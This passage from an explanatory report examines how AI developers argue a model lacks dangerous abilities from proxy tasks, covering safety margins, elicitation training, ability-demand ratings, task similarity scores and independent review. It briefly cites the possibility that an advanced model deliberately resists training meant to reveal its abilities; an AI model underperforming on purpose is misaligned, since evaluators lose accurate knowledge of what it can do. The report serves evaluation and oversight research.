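The margin needed depends on how much a task's difficulty might differ between people and models. In the earlier example of the 20 proxies, the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a harmful step two logits harder left it with a 1.5% chance. If the proxies might be three logits harder for the model than for people, the step would have to be five logits harder for people to give the same 1.5%. At the rate the models METR tested lose reliability on longer tasks, a step five logits harder would take people roughly 300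 times as long as the proxy, or about 50 hours if the proxy takes them ten minutes.

Testing a model on a series of versions, from easy to hard, also partly checks the assumed order. If the model fails an easier version but passes a harder one, the order is wrong somewhere. This check works best when each version is the next harder one with some of the work removed, as in the two plasmid tests. The developer still has to assume that the real step is harder than the hardest version.

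A margin can also shrink quickly. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model that barely fails every part of a dangerous task might learn enough during the attempt to succeed. They also warn that a single improvement in training could produce both the dangerous ability and the one meant to give early warning of it, so that the two appear at the same time. A model might then go from failing most of the versions to passing all of them between one release and the next.

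### Training the model on the proxy

Developers can also check whether a proxy is unusually hard for a model by training the model to do it. If the model's success rate rises from 10% to 70% after a little training on human demonstrations, its earlier failures probably came from something superficial, such as unfamiliar software. If the model still fails, the developer has better evidence that it lacks the ability.

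Training a model on demonstrations works only if the demonstrations suit the model. Clymer and colleagues say a model may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show. For example, people might demonstrate how to search a network by clicking through a graphical program, when the model could do it by writing a script. Training the model to click might leave its score low, even though it could find everything an attacker needs. Goemans and colleagues raise the same possibility and add that a state might have better training examples than the developer, such as a private collection of software flaws.

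Clymer and colleagues list three other ways that training can fail to bring out an ability: the training process may not work properly, the examples may be too few or too similar, or an advanced model might deliberately resist. Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on demonstrations, so it doesn't tie the model to a human method. But Clymer and colleagues consider its failures weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it can only reinforce successful behavior that the model happens to try. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has examples to train on for abilities beyond those of any person.

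Even when the training works, it corrects only the difficulty of the proxy. The real step may still be unusually easy for the model.

### Proxies that are hard for different reasons

Using several proxies helps most when they have little in common except the ability that matters. A developer might combine a practice server, a set of questions about code and a task in which the model repairs a flaw. Awkward software could make a model fail on the practice server but would not affect its answers to the questions.

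In the invented table, suppose the developer gives a second, very different proxy to the 18 models that failed the first. Three of the four that can do the harder task pass the second proxy, as do two of the 14 that can't. Of the 13 models that fail both proxies, only one can do the harder task, so the rate of false reassurance falls from 22% to 8%. But the number of models that pass at least one proxy and can't do the harder task rises from ten to 12. The developer could also make the inability argument for only 13 models instead of 18, because a model would have to fail both proxies.

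This assumes that the second proxy differs from the first. Ten practice servers built with the same software would provide little more evidence than one. Letting outsiders choose some of the proxies would make it harder for a developer to pick only ones that its model fails.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

If evaluators understand what makes tasks hard for a model, they should be able to predict its results on tasks it has never attempted. They could record their forecasts for a set of harmless tasks, run the model and see how often they were right.

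*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task by how much of various abilities it demands, instead of by how many people succeed at it. Its 18 scales run from 0 to "5+" and cover general abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five fields of knowledge, and two other sources of difficulty, including how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The team then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher.

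These ratings can explain how an ordering violation arises. The table gives an invented example with only two of the scales.

| | Attention | Knowledge of computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy demands (filling in a long form) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful step demands (exploiting a flaw) | 3 | 4 |
| A person's abilities | 5 | 2 |
| A model's abilities | 3.5 | 5 |

The person can probably fill in the form but knows too little to exploit the flaw, while the model can exploit the flaw but probably makes a mistake on the form. To rule out such a reversal, the developer would have to show that the harmful step demands at least as much as the proxy on every scale. A proxy that is a simplified version of the step usually meets this condition, but other kinds of proxy often don't. Evaluators can also rate a harmful step on these scales without anyone carrying it out, which is a big advantage over the direct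 test.

Zhou and colleagues tested how useful the ratings are by training a program to predict from them whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a language model they trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. The scores below show how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the tested model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

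| Questions | Prediction from demand ratings | Prediction from the text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A harmful step is probably most like a question from a new benchmark, since it may differ from everything the developer has tested. On new benchmarks, the program scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, so it put about 29% of such pairs in the wrong order. That is too many for a developer that needs to know the order of one particular pair.

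On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for predictions based on the text. An error of 4 points is still large if the developer wants to show that a model has less than a 1% chance of completing a harmful step.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

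Zhou and colleagues expect the predictions to improve as they add more varied questions. They say they had very few questions at the highest levels of demand, where many harmful steps would presumably fall. All the questions were text, and few involved acting over many steps, as an attack would. On new benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which is a concern because the leading models now all reason at length.

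The ratings also partly reflect how hard tasks are for people. One of the 18 scales is based on how long a task takes a competent person. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) write in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that each level on a scale roughly corresponds to a tenfold drop in the share of the world's population who would succeed. They are trying to ground the scales more firmly in results from school and reasoning tests. They find that, compared with people, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

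The ratings therefore still depend on people and models agreeing about what is harder within each ability. They don't require agreement across abilities, such as on whether a demanding visual task is harder than a demanding calculation. Since people and models disagree most across abilities, the ratings are an improvement on ranking tasks by human success alone.

### Publishing how similar the tasks are

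In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers publish a shared classification of tasks, with a measured similarity between each proxy and the task it stands for. In their example, experts would rate every task on 18 features, including its complexity, the knowledge and tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. A formula would then turn the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score.

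To find out how similar two tasks must be for one to stand in for the other, researchers would measure uplift on both tasks in many pairs. They would check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other, and whether it predicts better when the tasks are more similar. If it does, they could extend the result to dangerous tasks that nobody can test. Because this method measures what people can do with a model, it accounts for attackers who do the easy parts themselves.

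In a biology example, Vaccaro and colleagues calculate that two tasks with a similarity of 0.78 have an 88% chance of being a valid proxy pair, using numbers assumed purely for illustration. With the same numbers, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance, so the score would be useful only if real data showed that similarity had a much stronger effect.

The standard for a valid proxy is also low. The paper recommends a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task. At that minimum, uplift on the proxy explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task. Elsewhere, the paper asks for the proxy to explain more than 25%, which requires a correlation above 0.5. In the invented table of 40 models, passing the proxy and doing the harder task have a correlation of 0.33. This correlation is across models rather than pairs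 of tasks, but it shows that a modest correlation can coexist with a 22% rate of false reassurance.

A more basic problem for the inability argument is that the similarity score is the same whether the proxy is slightly easier or slightly harder than the real task. In the biology example, the real task has slightly higher ratings for complexity and expertise, but the score doesn't show which task was rated higher. A developer would need to publish the separate ratings as well as the score, and preferably results showing which task was harder for models.

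Vaccaro and colleagues also want to use new models' benchmark scores to forecast their uplift, so that developers need to repeat the slow human trials only occasionally. There is little data for this so far. They list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, but the data has been released for only one.

### Declaring the ordering for outside review

None of these methods can prove the ordering, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart would leave that decision to independent experts, who would review the assumptions a developer declares. Development of a high-risk system would continue only if the reviewers judged that the assumptions very probably hold. Developers should still run evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, but they should not draw conclusions from them about anything beyond the tests.

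In a useful declaration of the ordering, the developer would name each harmful step and its proxy, and state whether the proxy is part of the step, a simplified version of it, or only a task that people find easier. The developer would also give the number of violations of the ordering among comparable models, how much disagreement between people and models the safety margin could absorb, and what result would lead it to withdraw the claim. Readers of system cards currently often have to guess most of this.

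Clymer and colleagues suggest making the review more demanding by having a separate team of experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Regulators would consider it alongside the developer's safety case. The paper cites an inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, which recommended a similar change because safety cases can overlook dangers. In an AI review, the second team could search for a harmful step that the model can do even though it fails the proxy task for that step. One convincing example would be more informative than another general argument about difficulty. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case.

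The most serious practical objection is that developers may be unable to meet the standard. If 300 comparable models would have to fail a proxy to show that the rate of false reassurance is below 1%, no developer could show this by counting alone. Barnett and Thiergart accept that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so their rule might halt development of the most capable systems. They would consider that the right result when the danger is high enough. A regulator who disagreed could still require the declaration and, if it was weak, require stronger safeguards instead of a halt.

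Reviewers may also share the developer's mistakes. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial badly overestimated how many beginners would succeed at laboratory work, and a panel of similar experts might confidently approve a poor ordering. Reviewers would need the models' results on the tasks, and ideally access to the models, not just a written explanation.

The order of difficulty can also change with the amount of reasoning the user selects and with each release, so a six-month review may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Reviewers could save time by approving a testing method in advance and checking only the new results for each model.

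Finally, a detailed declaration could help attackers by showing them which harmful steps models can do easily. Barnett and Thiergart would publish the assumptions only where this is safe, and in particular where it would not alert attackers to new methods. The developer could give the sensitive parts to the reviewers in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers' judgment on the steps that matter most.
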